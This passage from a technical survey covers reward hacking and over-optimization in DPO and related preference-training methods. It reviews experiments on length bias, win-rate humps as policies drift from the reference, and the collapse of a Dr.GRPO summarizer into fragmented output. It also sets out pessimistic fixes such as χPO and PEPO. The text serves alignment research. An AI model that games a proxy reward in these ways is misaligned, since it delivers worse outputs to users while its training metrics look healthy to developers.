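The sum includes tokens that never follow that text in the data. When β is small, V is close to the largest Q, so one badly overestimated token can raise the value of everything that leads up to it. In this sense, DPO does evaluate its implicit reward on unseen text. But this is a theoretical interpretation. DPO never actually generates the overestimated token, collects a reward for it and reinforces it, so the argument from search still holds in a weaker form.

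DPO does not search for responses that a reward model scores highly. This should help most against rare, extreme errors, such as a very high score for a strange string of characters. It helps less with unrated responses in general, because DPO can still shift probability to responses that nobody has judged.

The protection also applies only while training stays offline. Online versions of DPO generate new responses and often score them with a reward model, so training again searches for responses that score highly. Many developers run reinforcement learning after DPO. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative DPO training, which uses a large β to keep the policy close to the reference model, can make reward hacking worse in a later online stage.

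### A bias in the pairs themselves

Avoiding search does not protect DPO from a bias already in the preference pairs. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters choose the longer one 60% of the time. These odds of 1.5 to 1 correspond to a reward difference of 0.41. If the reference policy gives each answer 50% of the time and β is 0.1, the DPO optimum multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The policy then gives the longer answer 98% of the time, compared with 69% if β is 0.5. DPO learns this bias from the labels without generating any answers, and RLHF with an accurate model of the same raters would reach the same result.

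Experiments suggest that policies extend a preference for length beyond the pairs they trained on. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well length alone predicted the implicit reward of responses to new prompts. Length was a much better predictor for a model with one billion parameters than for models with 2.8 or 6.9 billion. It was also a better predictor when the KL budget was small, so keeping the policy close to the reference didn't remove the dependence on length. The researchers suspect that models with limited capacity or a limited KL budget rely more on simple features.

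Correcting for one known bias is not enough to prevent reward hacking. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, the policy still over-optimized, which suggests that it was also exploiting other features.

An explicit reward model can sometimes make a policy more robust to biased preference data, because developers can train and regularize the reward model separately. Fisch and colleagues trained policies so that their implicit rewards matched the scores of explicit reward models. This method performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data.

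## Experiments on over-optimization in DPO

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO does over-optimize, a question the first DPO paper had left open. As they let their policies move further from the reference policy, response quality rose and then fell, much as Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF. How DPO compares with reinforcement learning is less settled. In two comparisons from 2024, methods that train on fresh responses did better than DPO, but in a 2026 experiment with a weak reward model, DPO ended far ahead.

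### Varying the KL budget

Rafailov and colleagues used three models from the open Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one to summarize Reddit posts and then trained it on about 92,000 preference pairs. They tried three direct methods and seven values of β, for a total of 63 combinations of model, method and β. Each method applies a different loss to the gap h between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses.

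| Method | Loss | Where the loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-h})$ | nowhere finite, since a wider gap always lowers it |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-h)$ | at any gap of 1 or more |
| IPO | $(h-1)^2$ | at a gap of exactly 1 |

Every run made one pass through the pairs. A version of GPT-4 then compared each trained model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, with the two presented in random order. The researchers plotted the win rate against KL for the finished models and checkpoints saved during training.

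Under all three methods, a smaller β let the policy move further from the reference model, which raised the win rate of its summaries up to a point and then lowered it. DPO and SLiC performed about equally well. IPO ended at lower KL for the same β and over-optimized less, probably because its loss also penalizes too large a gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected summaries.

In runs with a wide KL budget, win rate peaked after about 25% of the data and then fell, while KL kept rising. At a batch size of 128, the peak came after only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The researchers evaluated a few evenly spaced checkpoints, so the true peak may have come somewhat earlier or later. Even so, the decline began long before the model had seen any pair twice, so repeated exposure can't explain it.

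Larger models over-optimized less. The one-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the others, had lower win rates and began to over-optimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model declined least, and with IPO it declined little or not at all. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models can be optimized further before performance declines. In DPO the policy also acts as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, which may partly explain the pattern. But 6.9 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the researchers lacked the compute to test whether the trend continues in larger models.

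With 256 posts, chance can shift a win rate by about six points in either direction. The researchers also lacked the resources to repeat runs with different seeds, so the location of any single peak is uncertain. But chance is unlikely to produce the same hump in so many combinations. The pattern reappeared when they trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data.

They also fitted the formula of Gao and colleagues to their results, with GPT-4's win rate in place of the gold score. It fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in the square root of KL did about as well. The fit therefore confirms that the win rate rises and then falls as KL grows, but it is weak evidence that over-optimization has the same cause in DPO as in RLHF.

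### Why training curves miss the decline

Most importantly for claims about stability, the metrics that developers watch during training were poor predictors of win rate. Rafailov and colleagues compared each checkpoint's win rate with its loss and with the accuracy of its implicit reward, meaning the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher implicit reward. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. For IPO there was a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Loss was a similarly poor predictor.

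A developer could therefore train past the peak without noticing, because the loss could fall smoothly and accuracy could look normal while the summaries got worse. The hump shows that DPO is not robust to Goodhart effects over the range of KL tested, and given the missing correlation, developers can't infer robustness from a healthy training curve.

Loss and accuracy depend on responses already in the dataset, while the win rate depends on responses the policy generates. This is why no measurement on the rated pair could distinguish the near and far policies in the earlier three-response example.

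The accuracy result also counts against ordinary overfitting as the main cause. Rafailov and colleagues computed accuracy on held-out data, so if the policies had merely memorized chance features of the training pairs, the worse policies should have been less accurate. But the accuracy measurement, too, used a sample of 256, so they could have missed a modest relationship between accuracy and policy quality.

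Tang and colleagues similarly found that policies trained on a fixed dataset were better at picking the preferred response in a pair than policies trained on their own samples, but wrote worse responses. Even among similar runs, this accuracy had little correlation with the quality of the responses a policy wrote. In a 2026 sweep of Qwen3 models by Mahadik and colleagues, the run with the lowest validation loss often had poor chat quality, which suggests that the problem persists with newer models.

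A third number, the probability of the preferred responses, is easy to misread. It often falls during DPO training, which looks like a malfunction. But developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble samples from the reference policy. The average log-ratio over such samples is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

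which is never positive. Any policy that moves away from the reference makes it fall, including one that improves. In the toy case used to derive DPO, the optimal policy had log-ratios of 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B. Their average under the reference policy is −0.12, although the policy had learned exactly what it should.

When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against this fall in probability, they again found that win rate rose to a peak and then declined as the loss of probability grew. Likelihood displacement is therefore not a sign of damage in itself, and a developer can't tell from its size alone which side of the peak a model is on.

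KL is a more useful warning because it kept rising while quality fell. But the KL at which quality peaks depends on the model and the loss, so a safe value in one run may not be safe in another. The reliable check is to generate responses during training and have people or a good judge model compare them. This adds back some of the sampling and scoring that DPO was supposed to avoid.

### Answer length

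Of the features exploited in over-optimization, length is the easiest to measure. Park and colleagues used preference data with only a slight bias toward longer responses. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 (a 5% difference). In the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2 (8%). After DPO training, the model's answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, and many were longer than almost any response the raters had compared.

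Models trained with a smaller β wrote longer answers. Over-optimization would have this effect if the policy extended a weak preference for length far beyond the tested range. The longer answers are also evidence against the idea that offline training keeps a policy close to its data.

Park and colleagues then changed the objective, subtracting a penalty of α per token from the reward. The same derivation that produces DPO now gives

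$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)\Big]$$

where |y| is the length of a response in tokens. The extra term changes how strongly each pair pushes the policy. Suppose α is 0.01 and the two responses differ by 50 tokens. At the start of training, the pair has a weight of 0.38 if the preferred response is the longer one and 0.62 if it is the shorter one, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. Pairs in which raters chose the shorter response therefore count for more.

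The penalty brought answer lengths close to those of the model before DPO. At the same β, it slightly raised the win rate on dialogue and slightly lowered it on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4, the judge, tends to favor long answers, so a similar win rate with much shorter answers probably means that quality improved.

The gains were clearer at equal length. Penalized models with a small β wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO models with a β of 0.5, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. They had also moved further from the reference policy. Whether a high KL is harmful therefore depends on what the policy changes as it moves.

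The penalty did not remove the hump. When Rafailov and colleagues tried it with the 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, the penalized models had higher length-adjusted win rates, but their decline may have been worse. Over part of the KL range, they did worse than ordinary DPO.

This result is compatible with the dialogue run in which Park and colleagues saw the win rate improve throughout training after adding the penalty. They followed a single run over time, while this result covers many KL budgets on a different task. A length penalty can remove one shortcut and delay the peak without making the policy robust. The experiments don't identify the other features that the policies exploited.

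### Online and offline training at equal KL

Rafailov and colleagues trained no policies with reinforcement learning, so their curves can't show whether RLHF would have done better. Tang and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by using the IPO loss for both their online and offline methods and changing only where the training responses came from. The online method sampled responses from the current policy and ranked them with a preference model trained on the offline method's dataset, so it had no extra information about the gold model's preferences.

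They tested four datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Both methods' win rates rose and then fell as KL grew. The online method's win rate was generally higher at equal KL, and its peak was higher on every dataset. Its lead was largest for summarization and helpfulness. Gao and colleagues warned that KL is not a fair measure of optimization across different algorithms, but the comparison of peaks doesn't depend on KL.

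Tuning is unlikely to explain the difference. Tang and colleagues pooled the offline results over many settings but used one fixed, lightly tuned setting for the online method, which if anything favored the offline method.

They also tested several explanations for the gap. Online training uses more varied responses, and offline datasets may contain poor ones, but neither factor convincingly accounted for it. Larger policies didn't close the gap, and neither did a loss that avoids comparing the two responses in a pair. However, offline training improved when the researchers built the dataset from responses similar to those of the starting policy. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* gives a theoretical reason for this. DPO gets no direct signal about responses outside its dataset, so replacing the dataset with newer responses in several rounds can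 correct errors that a fixed dataset would not.

The experiment is strong evidence that sampling matters, but it doesn't compare DPO with PPO, because the online method used a direct method's loss and had no value function or policy gradient. Online training had a better curve but still over-optimized.

### DPO and PPO on safety and code

Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. To train a model that puts safety first, they treated the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Two learned models that were not used in training scored the results. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, the model released with the dataset, and lower harm scores are better.

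| Training of Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness | Harm | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| PPO | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| DPO | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| … and without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| … and without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
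| DPO, four rounds on new responses | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |

Ordinary DPO made the model somewhat safer but less helpful than before training. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe from the training data gave the highest helpfulness score in the table, above PPO's, but with many more unsafe answers. Also removing pairs in which both responses were safe made the model safer but much less helpful, because the model learns from those pairs which safe answer is more useful.

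Even after four rounds of DPO on newly generated responses, the model was still far less helpful than the one trained with PPO. It may have learned to give safe but unhelpful answers, which would exploit labels that put safety first, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this. The table also compares only finished models and doesn't show how quality changed as KL grew. It is therefore evidence that PPO works better here, but it doesn't measure how much either method over-optimized.

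The difference was smaller on general dialogue. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO won 42% against DPO and lost 30%, with the rest tied. PPO won 36% and lost 28% against DPO trained on new responses.

For programming, Xu and colleagues used test cases for feedback. The table gives the share of introductory APPS problems that each model solved within five attempts. For DPO, they trained on programs that the starting model had written, which they labeled by running the tests. If none of its programs for a problem were correct, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response.

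| Code Llama model | Before | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

DPO lowered the score at every model size. PPO also failed to help the smallest model, but its gains grew with model size. On the harder CodeContest problems, where DPO on the dataset's programs had reduced the success rate to zero, PPO raised the 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 15.2% to 22.4%.

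Test cases leave little to exploit, so these failures are better evidence that DPO learned poorly from this kind of data than that it exploited a flawed proxy. PPO could also use test results for each new program the model wrote, while DPO was limited to a small set of pairs.

The comparison has a weakness that mirrors the one in the 2023 DPO paper, because Xu and colleagues developed their improvements to PPO on some of the same tasks they used for the final comparison. Their results show what well-tuned PPO could do, not necessarily what an average team would have achieved. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares the two methods more broadly, across many preference datasets and evaluations, and also varies the reward model and the prompts used for PPO. It describes DPO as more efficient in compute, speed and engineering effort. Like most of the work by Xu and colleagues, it measures downstream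 performance rather than how quality changes as optimization pressure rises.

All of these comparisons date from 2024. The models are now old, and many developers have since replaced PPO with simpler algorithms such as GRPO.

### A case where DPO held up better

The best recent evidence in DPO's favor comes from an appendix to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026). The experiment trained the one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts and compared DPO with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

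The setup follows the gold-model design. The fine-tuned model generated two summaries for each of about 116,000 posts, and Skywork, an eight-billion-parameter reward model, labeled the better one. Dr.GRPO then optimized against a much smaller proxy reward model trained on these labels. Skywork also evaluated the finished policies by comparing their summaries with human-written ones.

| Method | Before training | Best during training | End of training |
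|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.7% | 52.3% | 49.2% |
| Dr.GRPO | 15.7% | 55.8% | 21.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 15.7% | 62.1% | 60.0% |

Dr.GRPO reached a higher peak gold reward than DPO but then lost 87% of what it had gained, while DPO lost about 8%. Dr.GRPO's decline is a clear case of over-optimization, because its proxy reward kept rising while its gold reward collapsed. When summarizing a post by a 17-year-old who didn't know how to turn down a girl after suggesting that he wanted to date her, the Dr.GRPO model produced a string of fragments separated by slashes, beginning "talks/ possible dates/ feelings for girl".

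DPO's decline, by contrast, may be noise. If the win rates are based on the 512 evaluation prompts that Ono and colleagues mention elsewhere, the fall from 52.3% to 49.2% amounts to 16 prompts. The 52.3% peak is also likely to be an overestimate, because it is the highest of several noisy measurements. The Dr.GRPO figures are averages over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points at the end of training. DPO's figures are reported without a standard deviation and probably come from a single run. Even so, seed variation is unlikely to explain the final gap of 28 points between the two methods.

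Unequal tuning doesn't explain the gap either. The researchers tried several values of β for DPO and reported the best. For Dr.GRPO, they used Skywork's win rates to choose among six strengths of the KL penalty, including none, and even the best ended at 21.0%. Tuning one coefficient was enough to get a good final model from DPO but not from Dr.GRPO.

Whether this makes DPO robust depends on how hard it optimized. Dr.GRPO's gold reward peaked at a KL of about 100 and then fell. Ono and colleagues don't report DPO's KL, so the DPO policy may not have gone far enough for its reward to fall too. Choosing the best β also hides any settings at which DPO did over-optimize. Rafailov and colleagues had found settings at which a Pythia model of the same size, also trained on Reddit summaries, began to decline almost immediately.

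But DPO's optimization can't have been very weak, since its best win rate was within four points of Dr.GRPO's. DPO achieved about nine tenths of Dr.GRPO's improvement and then roughly maintained it. A plausible reason it didn't decline much is that offline DPO doesn't search for high-scoring responses, whereas Dr.GRPO can keep finding errors in the proxy throughout training.

The data also suited DPO. The starting model had generated both responses in every pair, so the dataset covered the policy's likely outputs better than the human-labeled Reddit comparisons did. The result suggests only that DPO resisted over-optimization in one well-tuned run on favorable data. To show more, researchers would need to plot DPO and Dr.GRPO over the same KL range and include values of β small enough to push DPO past its peak.

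The result is still useful to a developer who can't measure true quality during training. Stopping Dr.GRPO at its peak would have produced a model at least as good as DPO's, but finding that peak requires a trustworthy judge, while DPO could run to the end with little apparent loss.

Dr.GRPO's collapse was not typical of the paper's summarization experiments. With four other models, from 1.5 to 6.9 billion parameters, it ended with win rates between 64% and 90%, well above where they had started. Even the one-billion-parameter model ended at 63% in a run with five times as much preference data. The collapse came from a small reward model trained on little data. But on AlpacaFarm's more varied instructions, Dr.GRPO left both of the models tested worse than before training. Ono and colleagues report no DPO results for any of these settings, so these results don't show which method would have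 performed better.

The last row of the table shows that reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model can also avoid the collapse. SignCert-PO, the paper's proposed method, measures the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would flip the sign of a response's advantage. It gives less weight to responses for which a tiny change would be enough, because the proxy can't reliably indicate whether they should be reinforced. SignCert-PO used the same kind of reward model as Dr.GRPO and lost only about two points after its peak, so the presence or absence of a reward model alone doesn't explain the difference between DPO and Dr.GRPO.

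Like other gold-model experiments, this one could not detect bias in its gold model, Skywork. As a check, Ono and colleagues had an unrelated model, Gemma 3, judge some of the same policies. Gemma 3 also ranked SignCert-PO far above Dr.GRPO (43.7% to 13.3%), but the check did not include DPO.

Reinforcement learning after DPO may reintroduce over-optimization. For policies first trained by DPO with β at 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38, *Pessimism's Paradox* reports cumulative reward-hacking damage of 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 respectively. Three settings are too few to establish a trend. The proposed cause is that a larger β makes the policy's output less varied, but this fits poorly with the measured entropies, a measure of that variety, which were nearly identical at about 0.81 to 0.82.

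## What a direct method needs for a guarantee against over-optimization

The decline in quality under DPO may occur because the preference pairs contain too little information to train a better policy, or because DPO uses that information badly. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the decline to DPO. They prove that a small change to its loss gives a guarantee against over-optimization that standard DPO lacks. The change makes the policy more cautious about responses that the data cover poorly, a caution that learning theorists call pessimism.

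### IPO and the unlimited margin

An earlier remedy, IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), addresses a narrower problem. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) pointed out that when one response wins every comparison, the Bradley–Terry model can match the 100% win rate only with an infinite difference in reward. The DPO loss therefore keeps falling as the losing response's probability approaches zero. This happens for any β, although a larger β slows the process.

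Unanimous labels are common in small samples. If people prefer A to B 80% of the time and a dataset contains three independent comparisons, A has a 51% chance of winning all three. The policy that best fits those labels never gives B, although one person in five prefers it.

IPO sets a fixed target for the gap between the two log-ratios:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\ell_\theta(x,y_w) - \ell_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

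With β at 0.1 the target is 5, so training multiplies the odds of A over B by about 148 and then stops. If A wins only 80% of many comparisons, the conflicting labels average out to a gap of 3. (The IPO loss in the 2024 over-optimization experiments had a target twice as large, which amounts to halving β.)

β now limits the margin even when labels are unanimous. But the target is the same whether one label supports it or a hundred do, so IPO isn't pessimistic. Like DPO, it also lets probability move to unrated responses, which fits the finding that IPO over-optimized less than DPO but still declined in most runs.

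### Covering one good policy or every policy

The coverage coefficient measures how well the reference policy's responses represent those of another policy π:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy. A policy that samples only from the better half of the reference policy's responses has a coefficient of 2. If a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 times, its coefficient is 10,000. The definition assumes that the reference policy wrote the responses in the dataset. If another source wrote them, the denominator should use that source's probabilities instead.

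Let J(π) be a policy's average true reward, π̂ the trained policy, n the number of preference pairs and π_c any policy chosen for comparison. Leaving out factors unrelated to coverage or n, the two kinds of guarantee are

$$\text{single-policy:}\quad J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi_c)}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{all-policy:}\quad J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\max_\pi C(\pi)}{n}}$$

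Theorists call these single-policy and all-policy concentrability. Under the single-policy guarantee, the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. With 10,000 pairs and a good policy whose concentrability coefficient is 2, the bound is proportional to 0.014. The all-policy guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. If that policy's coefficient is 10,000, the bound is proportional to 1, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The single-policy guarantee also applies to the starting model, because it is the reference policy and its coefficient is always 1. With enough data, training therefore can't make the model much worse.

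Standard DPO has only the all-policy guarantee. Huang and colleagues trace this to two errors in the fitted reward, one on the comparison policy's responses and one on the trained policy's. Each error can grow with the square root of the corresponding coverage coefficient. Good coverage of the comparison policy controls the first error. The second depends on which policy training produces, and since DPO treats its fitted reward as correct, it may produce one that the data barely cover. A pessimistic method subtracts a penalty large enough to cancel this second error.

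The KL penalty is too weak to provide a guarantee against over-optimization. The policy that always gives the one-in-10,000 response has a KL divergence of only 9.2 but a coverage coefficient of 10,000. RLHF uses the same penalty, and in earlier theoretical work PPO also had only the all-policy guarantee, at least for a simplified class of policies. Using a separate reward model therefore doesn't supply the missing guarantee.

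These are worst-case bounds. DPO can still do well in a particular run, as it did against Dr.GRPO.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues derive their method, χPO, by following the DPO derivation with a different penalty:

1. They add the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence. Chi-squared divergence averages the squared difference between the probability ratio π/π_ref and 1. Apart from constants, it equals the coverage coefficient, so it grows with the possible error in the reward.
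2. They solve for the reward, as in DPO. The KL term stays because chi-squared divergence alone can push a probability to exactly zero, where the formula fails.
3. The normalizing term cancels between the two responses, which leaves the DPO loss with log z replaced by z + log z, where z is the ratio π/π_ref. The method also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards.

Making a response ten times as likely as before raises its implicit reward by 2.3β under DPO and by 11.3β under χPO, so a χPO policy has to change much less to express the same preference. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy for a given reward can multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000 under DPO, but only by up to about 11 under χPO.

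Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. Response A is decent and common. One of B and C is excellent and the other is bad, and both are rare. Ten preference pairs drawn from the reference policy have a 12% chance of containing neither B nor C. The labels then can't show which of the two is the good one, and the fitted reward may get it backwards. With β at 0.1, the resulting policies are:

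| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Reference policy | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 5% | <0.1% | 0.2% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 40% | <0.1% | 1.6% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Both methods use the same wrong reward. DPO puts almost all of its probability on C, while χPO puts about a quarter there and still improves on the reference policy. Raising β helps DPO, but even its best setting reaches only about 0.34 here. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO's disadvantage becomes much larger as the dataset grows and the rare responses become correspondingly rarer.

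The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reference policy generated the responses, that the model can represent the optimal policy under the new penalty, and that implicit rewards stay within a known range. The best β also depends on the coverage of the comparison policy. Because developers don't know this coverage, the bound they get grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient instead of its square root. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, so it is little help in calculating how many labels a real project needs.

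For a practical test, Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. The table gives win rates judged by GPT-4o, averaged over three seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

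At the usual setting, β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between the methods is within the noise. χPO degrades much less at bad settings. Some of this advantage comes from comparing the methods at equal β, since the same β keeps a χPO policy closer to the reference. Despite its guarantee, χPO still lost eight points between the second and fourth passes at β = 0.05.

χPO needs almost no extra compute. The sacrifice is in the choice of data, because the guarantee no longer applies when developers train on responses written by other models.

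### DPO with an added supervised loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, reach pessimism through an adversarial reward model:

1. The reward model must fit the labels but otherwise scores the policy's responses as low as it can, relative to those of a baseline policy. A coefficient η sets the balance between the two aims.
2. The policy maximizes this adversarial reward minus the KL penalty. It gains little by moving to unrated responses, because the reward model is free to give them low scores.
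3. Under certain conditions, the order of the two optimizations doesn't matter. The best policy for each reward model then has the closed form used in the DPO derivation, and substituting it leaves a single loss.

With the dataset's preferred responses as the baseline, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

The added term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the preferred response. In the earlier three-response example, DPO couldn't distinguish the near policy from the far one, but the supervised loss is 0.11 for the near policy and 2.30 for the far one. Liu and colleagues explain that β in DPO only rescales each pair's gradient, whereas the supervised term changes the gradient's direction.

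The proof assumes that the true reward is bounded, that the reward model can represent it, and that the data cover both the comparison policy and the baseline. Swapping the order of the two optimizations also requires a condition close to convexity, which holds, for example, if averaging any two allowed reward functions gives another allowed one. Huang and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic for language models and prove that without it, the method can lose its single-policy guarantee.

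The measured gains are modest. Liu and colleagues trained two models with about seven billion parameters, following the recipes of the Zephyr chat models, and used GPT-4 to compare their answers with those of DPO versions. The new method won 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. Each figure is based on 150 comparisons, so chance can shift it by about eight points either way. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of single-turn instructions, the length-corrected win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other.

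Liu and colleagues also count the higher probability of preferred responses as evidence of less over-optimization. But the added loss term raises that probability directly, and a lower probability under DPO isn't by itself a sign of damage. The term takes little compute, but it gives developers another coefficient to tune and keeps the policy close to the responses in the dataset.

### PEPO

Developers often train on responses written by other models. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, and nobody outside OpenAI can compute GPT-4's probabilities for them. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, designed PEPO for this situation:

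1. PEPO splits the preference pairs into L separate subsets.
2. It trains one policy on each subset with a slightly more conservative version of the DPO loss. The policies share a frozen base model and differ only in small add-on layers called adapters.
3. For each response, it takes the lowest probability that any policy in the ensemble gives, after an adjustment for each prompt. Dividing by the total turns these minimums into a new policy.

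Suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, and another gives them 60%, 35% and 5%. PEPO takes the lower estimate for each response, which, ignoring the adjustment, gives 60%, 10% and 5%. These add up to 75%, so dividing each by 75% gives the combined policy's probabilities of 80%, 13% and 7%. An unlucky label can skew only the policy whose subset contains it.

There are too many possible responses to sum the minimums over all of them, so PEPO draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum probability across the policies divided by the probability under the policy that drew it. In the example, it accepts 75% of draws. It needs more draws when the policies disagree more. A faster version approximates the combination one token at a time.

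PEPO has a single-policy guarantee that doesn't require knowing where the responses came from. However, the proof treats prompts and responses as entries in a finite table, and the required data grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of responses. Text has an enormous number of possible responses. The proof also requires more policies than the experiments used. One prompt with three responses and a 5% failure rate would require 19 policies, while Barla and colleagues found that two or three worked best on language models. More policies did worse because each had less data.

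Barla and colleagues found that on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes and then fell substantially, for every model they tested. With a large enough ensemble, PEPO's win rate rose and then leveled off. They compared PEPO with the other pessimistic methods, each at its best point in training. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with the starting model, χPO won 70.7%, and DPO with a supervised loss won 69.7%. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%, respectively.

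PEPO gives up more of DPO's simplicity than the other two methods do. Generation is slower because every response involves several policies. Training also doesn't produce a single model that developers can save and train further, so PEPO suits only the last stage of training. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any direct method can have a single-policy guarantee for general policy classes when the source of the data is unknown.

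### Moving the reference policy and reweighting the pairs

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) introduce TR-DPO, which updates the reference policy during training. It either blends a fraction of the trained policy into the reference at every step or replaces the reference at fixed intervals. They argue that the DPO loss flattens as the policy learns the pairs, which makes it hard to reverse a fall in the preferred responses' probability. Updating the reference resets the loss. With a Llama 3 model, TR-DPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to as much as 27.7%.

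TR-DPO has no coverage guarantee, and it removes the fixed anchor that the KL penalty was meant to provide. Developers also can't save memory by computing the reference probabilities beforehand. The timing of updates matters too. On Anthropic's dialogue data, TR-DPO did worse than ordinary DPO when the reference was replaced every 64 steps, winning 29.6% of comparisons to DPO's 51.0%.

Importance sampling keeps the reference fixed and changes how much each preference pair counts. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, show that the DPO loss contains a squared term that acts like a KL penalty only if the current policy generated the responses. As the policy moves away from the data, the term stops constraining it. They therefore multiply each pair's loss by the product of the two responses' probability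 ratios, π_θ/π_ref. If the policy is half as likely as the reference to generate each response, the pair gets a quarter of its original weight. When the reference policy generated the data, the weighted loss equals, on average, the loss of online DPO.

The drawback is noisier gradients. Ratios multiply over tokens, so the weights can become extremely large, and Nguyen and colleagues cap them, which introduces some bias. The weights can also become too small. If each token in a 100-token response becomes 5% less likely, the ratio for the response falls to 0.006, and the pair almost drops out of training. The method therefore gives up some optimization stability for protection against over-optimization. Nguyen and colleagues report better results than with DPO, especially when β is small.

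### Bad luck in both directions

Rashidinejad and Tian distinguish two kinds of reward hacking that arise from chance in sparse data. Type I includes the earlier case of a bad response that wins its only comparison by luck. In Type II, a good response with few labels looks worse than it is, and training damages a model that already gave that response often.

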